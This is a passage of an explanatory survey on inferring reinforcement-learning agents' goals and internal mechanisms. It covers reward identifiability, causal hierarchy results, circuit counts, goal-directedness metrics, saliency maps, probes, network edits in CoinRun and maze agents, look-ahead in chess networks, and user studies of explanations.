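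The usual remedy is to observe the agent in more environments. Observing it in a single flood distinguishes reward A from reward B, though many other rewards would fit its behaviour in both conditions. Amin and Singh showed that an analyst who could observe an agent under all possible dynamics could identify its reward, apart from the scale and an added constant, but their result applies only if the agent behaves optimally.

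### Goals and mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the agent plans well. They were writing about machines that infer what people want from what they do, but their first result holds for any policy. They split a policy π into a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into actions, so that p(R) = π. For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and output π. The agent on the stepping stones may therefore want to cross and be planning well, want to avoid crossing and be planning as badly as possible, or want nothing.

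Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The reversed explanation only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner, which hardly lengthens the program. Other bad explanations are shorter still. In one, the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the largest immediate reward. This takes little more code than the policy itself. No correct explanation can be much shorter than the policy, since running the planner on the reward yields the policy.

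This argument has two weaknesses. Program length depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one, which nobody has managed to define. They also only conjecture that the explanation people would accept is longer than the bad ones, though the argument about reversed goals doesn't need this conjecture. Their evidence for it is about the complexity of human biases, and the errors of a small maze agent may be much simpler to describe.

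Testing the agent in more environments would not reveal a reversed goal, because the two minus signs cancel in every environment. For the same reason, an analyst who only wants to predict what the current agent will do doesn't have to choose between the explanations. The choice would matter if further training improved the agent's planning without changing its goal, because the explanations predict opposite changes in behaviour.

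Armstrong and Mindermann respond to their own result by adding what they call normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible planning. People cannot get these assumptions from observation alone, but they seem to share many of them, since they often agree about one another's aims and mistakes. The CoinRun researchers relied on one when they concluded that their agent had the wrong goal. An agent that gets past monsters and obstacles could in principle want the coin but run past it because of a peculiar defect, but few people would find that plausible. Examining the agent's internals may also help, because a network that compares the results of different actions works differently from one that looks up a stored response, even if the two always act alike.

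### What watching and intervening leave open

Interventions reveal causes that observation leaves hidden, as the grass-and-sand maze showed. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove that this is true in almost every case. In one of their examples, doctors give a drug mainly to patients with a symptom that occurs only in people who naturally resist the disease. About 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of the others. But if everybody were given the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it.

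An experiment would therefore count against the drug. But in the same model, the doctors were choosing well, because about 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with the drug, and it would have saved only about 2% of the untreated patients who died. No experiment can measure these percentages directly, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

The general result applies to structural causal models with finitely many observed variables and no causal loops. For every such model, another one produces the same observations but different effects of intervention. For almost every model, another matches it on all observations and interventions but differs on counterfactuals. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. One exception is a model in which one variable always copies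 another, because no hidden variation remains that could make the counterfactuals differ.

An invented example shows the second gap. An agent comes to a fork where the analyst sometimes hangs a sign. It goes left in half of the rollouts with the sign and half of those without it. One explanation is that the agent ignores the sign and a random number determines which way it goes. Another is that the random number determines how the agent reacts to the sign, so that in half of the rollouts it goes left only if it sees a sign, and in the other half only if it doesn't. Both explanations predict that the agent will go left 50% of the time, with or without the sign, in every experiment that assigns the sign at random. Suppose that in one rollout the sign was up and the agent went right. Without the sign, it would still have gone right under the first explanation, but it would have gone left under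 the second.

The problem disappears if the analyst can fix the random seed, because they can then rewind the rollout, remove the sign and see what the agent does. The theorem applies to an analyst who has only the results of observations and experiments and cannot hold the hidden causes fixed. An analyst can hold them fixed in a simulator, but not in a recording of an agent in a real company's network.

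Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible under their theorem, but the analyst has to add assumptions to the data, such as a diagram of which variables can affect which. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, worked out exactly when experimental results can answer a counterfactual question and when observations can answer a question about interventions, and gave algorithms for computing the answers. Someone who built an agent's environment already knows much of the diagram, such as that the agent's turn cannot change the floor it started on, but the part inside the agent is harder to draw.

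### Circuits that all pass the test

Analysts who look inside a network face a similar problem. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers propose as the source of some behaviour, and a full explanation gives both its location and the algorithm it carries out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standard tests would single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to list all or nearly all of the candidates.

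The first example was a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute this function. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

One standard test runs a proposed circuit on its own and compares its output with the whole network's. In the XOR network, 85 circuits passed perfectly. Researchers then have to interpret what each unit in a circuit computes. On average, there were 535.8 ways to interpret a circuit's units as logic gates that were consistent with its activity, which gives more than 45,000 explanations for one tiny network.

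Another test starts from a candidate algorithm. Researchers change an internal value in the network and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms this way and found that both fitted perfectly and that there were 159 ways to match their steps to the network's units.

When the researchers widened the network's hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks they trained had exactly one circuit explanation. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

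These numbers probably overstate the difficulty in practice. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so there was little behaviour to test the explanations against. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. The first test is also lenient, because a circuit that works alone is sufficient for the behaviour, but the whole network might not rely on it. Some of the 85 circuits may be backups for each other. A stricter test would also require researchers to show that the parts they leave out make no difference. Méloux and colleagues recommend work on criteria like this, and found that choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. They accept that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem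 to disappear in larger models should show why.

They also consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique, and accepting any that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. That is reasonable as long as the predictions have been checked where they will be used, because two circuits that agree on four inputs may disagree on a fifth.

### When talk of goals is warranted

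The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly argued that people are justified in describing a system as if it had beliefs and goals when this helps them predict its behaviour. He called this approach the intentional stance. On this view, an analyst can say that an agent is trying to cross a river without first finding that goal represented in the network.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. They start with a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and calculate how an agent would act if it pursued that utility with a given level of competence but was otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, the predicted probability of action d in situation s is

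π_β(d | s) = e^(β × u(d, s)) / Σ e^(β × u(d′, s))

where u(d, s) is the expected utility of the action and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β represents competence. At zero the choices are random, and as β grows they approach the best possible ones. The measure is then

MEG = maximum over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and E is the average over what the agent really does. MEG therefore measures how much better the utility function predicts the agent's choices than random guessing would. With several decisions in a row, the scores add up, and u also takes in expected future utility.

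MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese −1. The best fit is β = log 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, and guessing gives log ½ = −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. They mention a signed version of MEG that would distinguish the mouse that always seeks cheese from the one that always avoids it.

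The measure also accounts for how easily an agent could succeed by luck. In a gridworld with a cliff, the researchers enlarged the target area from one square to up to four and calculated the best policy for each size. The policy's score for the official reward fell as the target grew, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming at it.

MEG cannot distinguish between goals that predict the same choices. In the river example, an agent that always takes the stones in training scores 0.69 for both reward A and reward B. If the river then floods in half of the rollouts, the two rewards no longer predict the same choices. If the agent still always takes the stones, its score for reward A stays at 0.69, but its score for reward B drops to about 0.06.

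MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The score may be intractable to calculate in large environments, and calculating it requires being able to run various policies in the environment. Two nearly identical agents can get very different scores if one early choice takes them into different parts of the environment. The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the analyst measures. Any deterministic agent looks perfectly goal-directed if its own actions count as the outcomes, and an agent pursuing an unmeasured outcome may look aimless. The researchers therefore advise treating a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that the agent has none.

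*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and argues that researchers who look for goals inside a network have trouble saying what would count as one. This criticism has some force because the score depends on which outcomes the analyst chooses. It is much less damaging if the analyst states which outcomes and environments the score covers and claims only that the goal predicts the agent's choices in those cases better than the alternatives tried.

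## Looking inside trained agents

When several explanations fit an agent's behaviour, the network's internal activity can help to distinguish between them. But this activity is unlabelled, and people can read patterns into it as easily as they can into a set of rollouts. In the sounder studies, researchers therefore change the part of the network they have interpreted and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Many early claims about game-playing agents were made without this test.

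### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture that highlights the parts of an agent's input that most affect its output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. Their software blurs a small patch of the current frame, feeds the altered frame to the network and measures how much the output changes. It repeats this for patches across the whole frame. For a patch centred on the point (i, j), the score is

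S(i, j) = ½ × ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where I is the original frame, I′ is the frame with the blur, and π gives the network's raw score for each available action. The double bars and the square mean that the differences between the two sets of scores are squared and added up.

Suppose an agent scores its two actions at 2.0 and 1.0, and blurring the ball changes the scores to 1.4 and 1.2. The saliency of the ball is ½ × (0.6² + 0.2²) = 0.20. If the blur had changed the scores to 2.6 and 0.8 instead, the saliency would also be 0.20, even though the blur would have strengthened the agent's preference for its first action rather than weakened it, so the map shows where information affects the output but not what the effect is.

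Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that beat the built-in opponent at Pong over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But while the agent lined up the shot, the saliency maps highlighted almost nothing except its own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the ball and the opponent are fully predictable. An obvious test would be to make the opponent slightly unpredictable and see whether the shot starts to fail, but they based their conclusion on the maps.

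The researchers tested the saliency maps themselves on agents trained to use a hint. These agents learned to copy a stronger "expert" agent, and pixels added at the top of each frame gave away the expert's most probable action. Control agents saw random pixels there. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by their play, but the maps differed clearly in all three games. So a saliency map can reveal that an agent relies on something it shouldn't, at least when the cue is as simple as a few pixels in a fixed place.

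In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims, from 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three of the claims. For one, that evidence was more saliency maps. For the other two, they changed what was in the game to see how the agent responded. Some claims were barely testable, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

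Atrey and colleagues recommend splitting each claim into the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned to represent, and the resulting behaviour. They tested three claims with Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games that let experimenters change the game's state directly. Blurring pixels can produce a screen that the game would never show, and a network's response to such a screen may reveal little about how it plays.

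One claim was that strong agents in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, aim at tunnels. People inferred this because the agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and the tunnel is then highly salient. If the agents did aim at tunnels, a tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right, so location was a confounder. Moving the ball and paddle to match didn't restore the pattern. They measured saliency rather than where the ball went, so the result undermines the saliency map as evidence that the agents aim at tunnels, but doesn't show that they never do.

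In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The experimenters froze the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. Every manipulation changed the agent's reward, typically because the agent died early, yet the score's saliency over time stayed almost the same. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered, which few people would have guessed, but it did not show which changes would do the most harm.

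The last claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to watch for nearby threats. This claim came from the experimenters' own viewing of the maps. When they moved each of the five enemies nearer and further away, they found almost no correlation between distance and saliency (−0.063 to 0.039). They recommend using saliency maps to explore an agent's behaviour, but not to explain it.

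Better saliency maps would solve only part of the problem. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five ways of making these maps on agents for four games. They checked whether each map depended on what the network had learned, since a map that looks the same for a scrambled network can't explain what the agent learned. They also degraded the inputs to see whether the areas marked as important affected the output. A map that passes both checks faithfully shows which pixels matter to the agent, but an interpretation of those pixels, such as "it aims at the tunnel", still needs its own test.

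### Linear probes

Instead of asking which pixels matter, a researcher can ask whether the network represents a particular concept. A linear probe is a small model that estimates some property of the agent's situation from the activity in one layer of the network:

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activities of the layer's units. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b on examples with known answers, leaving the network unchanged. If the estimates are accurate on new examples, the layer contains the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

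AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could accurately recover many human chess concepts from its network. Nothing in the training had rewarded human-like play or human-like activity. The researchers also probed the network at different stages of training. Many concepts became predictable around the same time as the program's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly, which suggests a critical period of learning. (Later work looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes teaching some of them to grandmasters.)

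These results don't show that AlphaZero uses those concepts to choose its moves. Decoding a concept shows only that the network carries the information, which it may never use. For example, an orchard agent might have a layer of two units, where h₁ is 1 when a green apple is in view and h₂ is 1 when it is raining, and the rest of the network scores "walk forward" as 3h₁. A probe with a weight of 0 on h₁ and 1 on h₂ detects rain perfectly, but changing h₂ has no effect on what the agent does.

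A probe can also find a concept that the network doesn't represent. Suppose the second unit is missing, and green apples appear mostly on wet days. A probe for rain will put its weight on h₁ and predict rain fairly well. If the researcher then changes h₁, the agent's behaviour changes, and it looks as if the agent responds to rain. To catch this, the researcher has to test the probe on dry days with green apples and wet days without them.

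*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) combined probes with behavioural tests, using versions of AlphaZero that play the board game Hex. The behavioural tests present positions in which a player who uses a concept should choose a particular kind of move. The study also measured both how accurate a probe becomes and how easily it detects a concept, and found that ease of detection gave more stable results. An agent that passes both kinds of test probably uses the concept somehow, but an intervention is needed to test whether it uses the particular activity that the probe reads.

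### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

One of the clearest interventions on an agent's internals also used CoinRun, the game in which agents ran past the moved coin. *Understanding RL Vision* examined a middle layer in the network of an agent trained on randomly generated levels. It grouped the layer's activity into a handful of features and looked at the scenes in which each feature was most active. Some features responded to coins, others to enemies or buzzsaws. It then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the network's estimate of its chances of finishing the level.

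With this tool they could usually work out why the agent had failed. The agent has no memory, so in one level it jumped into a buzzsaw that an enemy had briefly hidden from view. In another, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin feature.

Saliency maps had also seemed persuasive, so the experimenters tested these readings by editing the network's weights by hand. One edit blocked the buzzsaw feature, and a separate edit blocked the feature for enemies moving left. If they had understood the features correctly, each edited agent should fail more often because of the hazard whose feature was blocked, but not because of other hazards. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed.

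| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The damage was specific. Collisions with enemies moving right did rise after the second edit, but enemies can change direction, so an agent that fails to detect an enemy moving left may hit it after it turns.

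The bottom row gives the agent's failure rate when the buzzsaws are invisible. By that measure, the edit made the agent (12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 39% blind to them. Repeated edits raised this to around 50%, but the experimenters couldn't go further without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the tool missed. Without the invisible buzzsaws for comparison, the explanation might have seemed complete, because the edit raised the failure rate from 0.37% to 12.76%.

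This kind of analysis may work only on some agents. The experimenters trained more agents, each on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two experimenters judged what share of each agent's features made sense. On average, they could interpret 20% of the features in agents trained on 100 levels and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The agents trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised when each level would end, and their features focused on irrelevant background objects. The experimenters suspect that features become interpretable when training is varied enough to force an agent to generalise. They call this hypothesis highly unproven, partly because the judgements were subjective and the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen.

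### The mouse and the cheese

Blocking a feature shows that the agent needs it. An analyst who has found what directs an agent towards a target should also be able to send the agent somewhere else. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tests this on one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes fetches it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

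They started by predicting whether the mouse would reach the cheese in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two routes. The predictions used three distances: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the distance from the cheese to the corner. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. When the number of steps was the same, the mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was closer in a straight line, such as cheese just behind a wall, even though only the number of steps affects how soon it gets the reward.

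Then they looked halfway through the network, where the activity forms 128 grids, or channels, of 16 by 16 numbers. They picked out 11 channels by eye that had high values wherever the cheese was. If these channels carry only the location of the cheese, overwriting them with their values from a different maze with cheese in the same place shouldn't affect the mouse's behavior. Values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should redirect the mouse. In 200 mazes, overwriting the channels changed the most probable action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and 11% when they matched. The large gap supports the hypothesis, but walls or other details must also affect these channels, since the second figure isn't zero.

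The team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports a much weaker result from the same kind of test. That test measured the average change in the mouse's action probabilities over the whole maze, which was 1.26% for different cheese locations and 0.88% for matching ones. Alex Turner, who directed the project, thought this was weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true. But most squares in a maze offer no real choice between cheese and corner, so averaging over all of them makes an effect at the fork look smaller.

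The most memorable experiment changed one number out of 32,768. The researchers set a single point in channel 55 to a high value, and the mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this control, they took the probability that the mouse would walk straight to a target and converted it into an average per step:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

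where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the right move at each of n steps. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 after edits to channel 55 and 0.695 after edits to all 11 channels. The difference is larger than it looks, because on a ten-step path these scores correspond to a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of making every move correctly. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must contain other mechanisms for finding cheese, just as the CoinRun agent had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Targets far from the route to the top right were also harder to reach.

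In another experiment, the team recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference while the mouse was walking. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. Using random numbers of similar size instead made its movements incoherent, so the effect wasn't just general damage. But the subtraction worked in other mazes only if the cheese was in the same place or nearby. This suggests that the edit hides cheese at one spot on the screen rather than removing an interest in cheese altogether.

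A reader of the blog post raised the same doubt about channel 55, asking why it should count as part of the mouse's motivation when it might just encode where the mouse perceives the cheese to be. The reply was that by "cheese-seeking motivation" the team means whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a place that normally contains cheese, which includes the channel. This definition is consistent, but it leaves out most of what people usually mean by a goal. The experiments show that high values in these channels attract the mouse to a location. To separate the mouse's goal from its perception, researchers would need an edit that changes how the mouse responds to the cheese without changing where it perceives the cheese to be.

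### Predictions made in advance

Results like these can seem obvious in hindsight, so Turner, posting as TurnTrout, asked readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to write down probabilities before the team published its findings. Shard theory is the view that training gives an agent several goals, each active only in some situations. Several readers replied in enough detail to compare their predictions with what the team later reported.

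| Prediction | Probabilities from readers | What the team reported |
|---|---|---|
| Other things equal, the mouse is likelier to take cheese that lies closer to the top right | 90% (one reader) | Yes, and this was the strongest factor |
| Changing at most 0.1% of the activity can send the mouse to a range of places in 75% of mazes | 10%, 20%, 20%, 60%, 62% | One changed number often works, but less reliably away from the upper right |
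| Edits cannot send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes a third of the time | 75% (one reader) | Rough estimate of 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right |
| The network has a single objective that it plans over | 0.5%, 10%, 10%, 80% | No, several goals that depend on context |

The readers' predictions had mixed success. Most readers who gave a figure doubted that such tiny edits would give much control, and they underestimated how far changing a single number could move the mouse. The reader who put 80% on a single objective did badly by the team's account, but the team was judging a theory it favoured, and the question was loosely worded. The reader who gave a single objective 0.5% put 99% on "something else weirder" and wrote that the figure for several goals depended on the definition. The blog post concedes that the mouse's goals are richer than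 "get the cheese" and "go to the top right", so that reader's answer is defensible too.

Making predictions is a useful discipline for researchers too. Turner had stated that he expected the fork's distance from the corner to have the opposite effect from the one the team measured, so his surprise was on record. The team later decided that this effect was a statistical artefact. Turner admits that he was too excited to write down a prediction before moving the high values in channel 55. The team also didn't have answers to all of its own questions, and had included some of them so that readers couldn't guess the results from the questions.

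One reader suggested improving registered predictions by stating what you expect if your main assumption holds and what you expect if it doesn't. Someone who records only a single probability can explain away a wrong guess and keep the assumption. Recording both expectations would make the predictions more like the orchard analyst's table, which had a column for each explanation.

### Plans in Sokoban and chess

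A network might also represent things that haven't happened yet. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a cramped warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable, and good play seems to require planning. Some agents play well although nobody built a planning procedure into them. Their success might come from internal plans or from many learned habits.

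*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) investigates one such agent, whose recurrent network can process the same position several times before it acts. The paper identifies concepts relevant to planning, probes the network for them, and then intervenes on the network. A concept is relevant to planning if it concerns the future, such as the direction in which a box will next leave a given square. If a probe can read this direction for every square before the agent moves, its outputs together look like a route on the map. But the agent might not use this information to choose its moves, just as a probe for rain can succeed on an agent whose actions don't depend on the weather.

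The intervention experiments use levels that offer the agent or a box a shortcut, which a competent agent should normally take. The experimenters add activity to the network in the directions that the probes identified, to represent a longer route, and check whether the agent follows that route. If it does, it is using those representations to choose its moves, because random damage could make it play badly but would be unlikely to make it take that particular detour. The paper extends the analysis to agents of different sizes, another network architecture and a simplified Pac-Man. It also examines whether the representations emerge in training together with behaviour that looks like planning.

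*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) is a similar study of a network that was not trained for research. The network comes from Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program that normally combines it with a search through possible continuations. The study examined the network on its own to see whether it looks ahead without the search, using tactical puzzles that have a single best line and are hard to judge without considering later moves.

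Their main tool was activation patching, which copies part of a network's activity from one run into another. The experimenters overwrote the activity belonging to one square of the board and measured how far the log-odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), fell. If the probability p drops from 0.9 to 0.5, for example, the log-odds fall from 2.2 to 0. Patching the squares where pieces would land later in the winning line had unusually large effects. This is evidence of look-ahead, because a network that only reacted to the current position would have no special use for those squares. Disabling individual components of the network produced further evidence of look-ahead.

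They say that they don't know the algorithm, and that they tested only whether the network follows one line of play, not whether it compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. Its look-ahead also varies greatly from position to position, so the general finding that it looks ahead doesn't reliably predict what it does in a particular game.

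Even when look-ahead works, it may not decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network seems to find the right move partway through its computation and then chooses a different one. The paper concludes that look-ahead does not break down in these positions, but learned priors, or general expectations about which moves are good, override it. An analyst who had correctly identified the look-ahead and read its output would therefore have predicted the wrong move.

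### Testing a whole hypothesis

Most of these interventions test one link in an explanation at a time. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a method for testing an entire explanation of how a network produces some behaviour. The method is based on the idea that any such explanation implies which parts of the network's activity could be swapped for activity from other inputs without affecting the behaviour. It makes all of those swaps and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

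Suppose an invented orchard agent has a network with three groups of units. The hypothesis is that group A signals whether an apple is green, group B signals whether it is in view, the agent approaches if both are true, and group C doesn't matter. To test this on a scene with a green apple in view, the analyst replaces each group's activity with its activity from another scene. For A, this is a randomly chosen scene that also has a green apple. For B, it is another random scene with an apple in view, and for C it can be any scene. The network then finishes its computation with these replacements. The test on the maze channels was a small version of this test, since it swapped in activity from mazes that matched in the one respect that was supposed to matter.

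If the hypothesis is right, the agent should act as before. If group B also carries the distance to the apple, and the agent uses it, the swaps will mix up near and distant apples and the behaviour will deteriorate. A common way of scoring the result uses the network's loss, a number that is higher when its outputs are worse:

recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

Here L_original is the loss of the untouched network, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L_random is the loss if the outputs are unrelated to the inputs. If these losses are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.2, the hypothesis recovers (1.2 − 0.3) / (1.2 − 0.2) = 90% of the performance.

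A vague hypothesis can easily get a high score. The hypothesis that every part of the network matters in every detail permits no swaps, so it scores 100%. The score therefore means little unless the analyst also reports how much the hypothesis allowed the method to scramble. Two hypotheses that both allow a lot of scrambling may still both score well, which is consistent with what Méloux and colleagues found when they counted the circuits that passed a test.

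The average can also hide the cases that an assessor cares about. Suppose the original agent walks into a ditch in 10 of 100 scenes, and the scrubbed agent does so in 10 others. If each failure adds the same amount to the loss, the average loss is unchanged and the score is 100%, but the hypothesis explains none of the original failures. Comparing the two agents' actions scene by scene would reveal the mismatch. Neither the score nor this comparison covers scenes outside the test set, where a group of units that seemed irrelevant may matter.

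Another remedy is to test each desirable property of an explanation separately. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to six circuits proposed in earlier work. The tests check how well each circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. The whole network, treated as a circuit, would trivially pass the first test but fail the last.

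## Studies of whether explanations help people

An explanation can pass every test on an agent's network without helping the person who has to judge the agent. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers give it to people and test what they can do with it. Few papers include such a study. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) and notes that only 16 of them reported one.

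### Opinions and performance

In many of these studies, participants rate their satisfaction with an explanation, their understanding of the agent and their trust in it, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. In others, they do a task with a right answer, such as predicting the agent's next action. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) call the ratings subjective measures and the task results objective measures. They argue that ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation but not whether it serves its purpose. Ratings may also depend on who the participants are and how the researchers word the questions.

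In the orchard example, someone told that the agent prefers green apples might be satisfied and rate their understanding at 5. They would then wrongly predict that the agent will walk to a green apple hidden by mist. A prediction task would expose this mistake, but the rating would not.

Gyevnar and Towers compare several such tasks:

| Task | What the participant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
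| Next action | Predicts what the agent will do next | May be easy to guess, and reveals little about long-term behaviour |
| Goal | Picks the agent's goal from a list | Requires several agents trained on different rewards |
| Sub-goal | Predicts the agent's next intermediate aim | Nobody agrees on what a sub-goal is |
| Counterfactual | Finds a change to the situation that would change the agent's action | The smallest such change is expensive to compute |
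| Teamwork | Completes a task with the agent | People can do well without the explanation |

Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. Someone might predict each of an agent's moves correctly without knowing what it is working towards, or recognise the better of two agents without knowing what is wrong with the other.

Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure whether an explanation changes what people do. A misleading explanation can change people's behaviour too, so researchers also need to know the right answer and check whether the explanation moves people towards it.

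### Predicting the next action

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) tested explanations of an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. A person first draws a graph of causes in the game. The graph shows, for example, that supply depots and barracks make it possible to train soldiers, who destroy enemy units and buildings. While the agent trains, software fits equations that estimate how much each action changes each quantity.

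The software answers a "why" question by giving the action's immediate effect and the quantities that lead directly to reward. For a "why not" question, it also works out the conditions that would favour the other action and reports the difference. If someone asks why the agent isn't building barracks, the software might answer that more supply depots are desirable now, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

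Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and split them into four groups of 30. One group got no explanations, one got simpler explanations that named a relevant variable, and two got causal explanations, one group in a short version and the other in a more detailed one. Participants watched five 15-second clips, and those in the explanation groups could ask about the agent's actions. They all then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They scored two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong prediction, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8 out of 16.

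The average score was 8.53 without explanations, 8.97 with relevant variables and 10.90 with short causal explanations. The group with short causal explanations did better than each of the other two by a statistically significant margin. When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", the scores corresponded to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with short causal explanations and 4.2 without explanations. The group with detailed causal explanations averaged only 10.20, which was not significantly better than the group without explanations.

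Participants found the short causal explanations more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, but didn't rate their own understanding significantly higher. None of the four measures of trust differed significantly either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction to develop trust, or that their agent wasn't a trustworthy player. If the agent played poorly, a good explanation shouldn't have made people trust it more.

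A weakness of this method is that the graph describes the game rather than the agent's network, and always ends in the official reward. If the agent had learned a wrong goal, as the CoinRun agents did, the answers to "why" would still give the intended one. Madumal and colleagues checked whether their equations predicted the agent's actions. The simplest version was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft but only 56.9% for a simulated walking robot. People who received explanations of the robot would therefore have been learning about a model that often predicted its actions wrongly.

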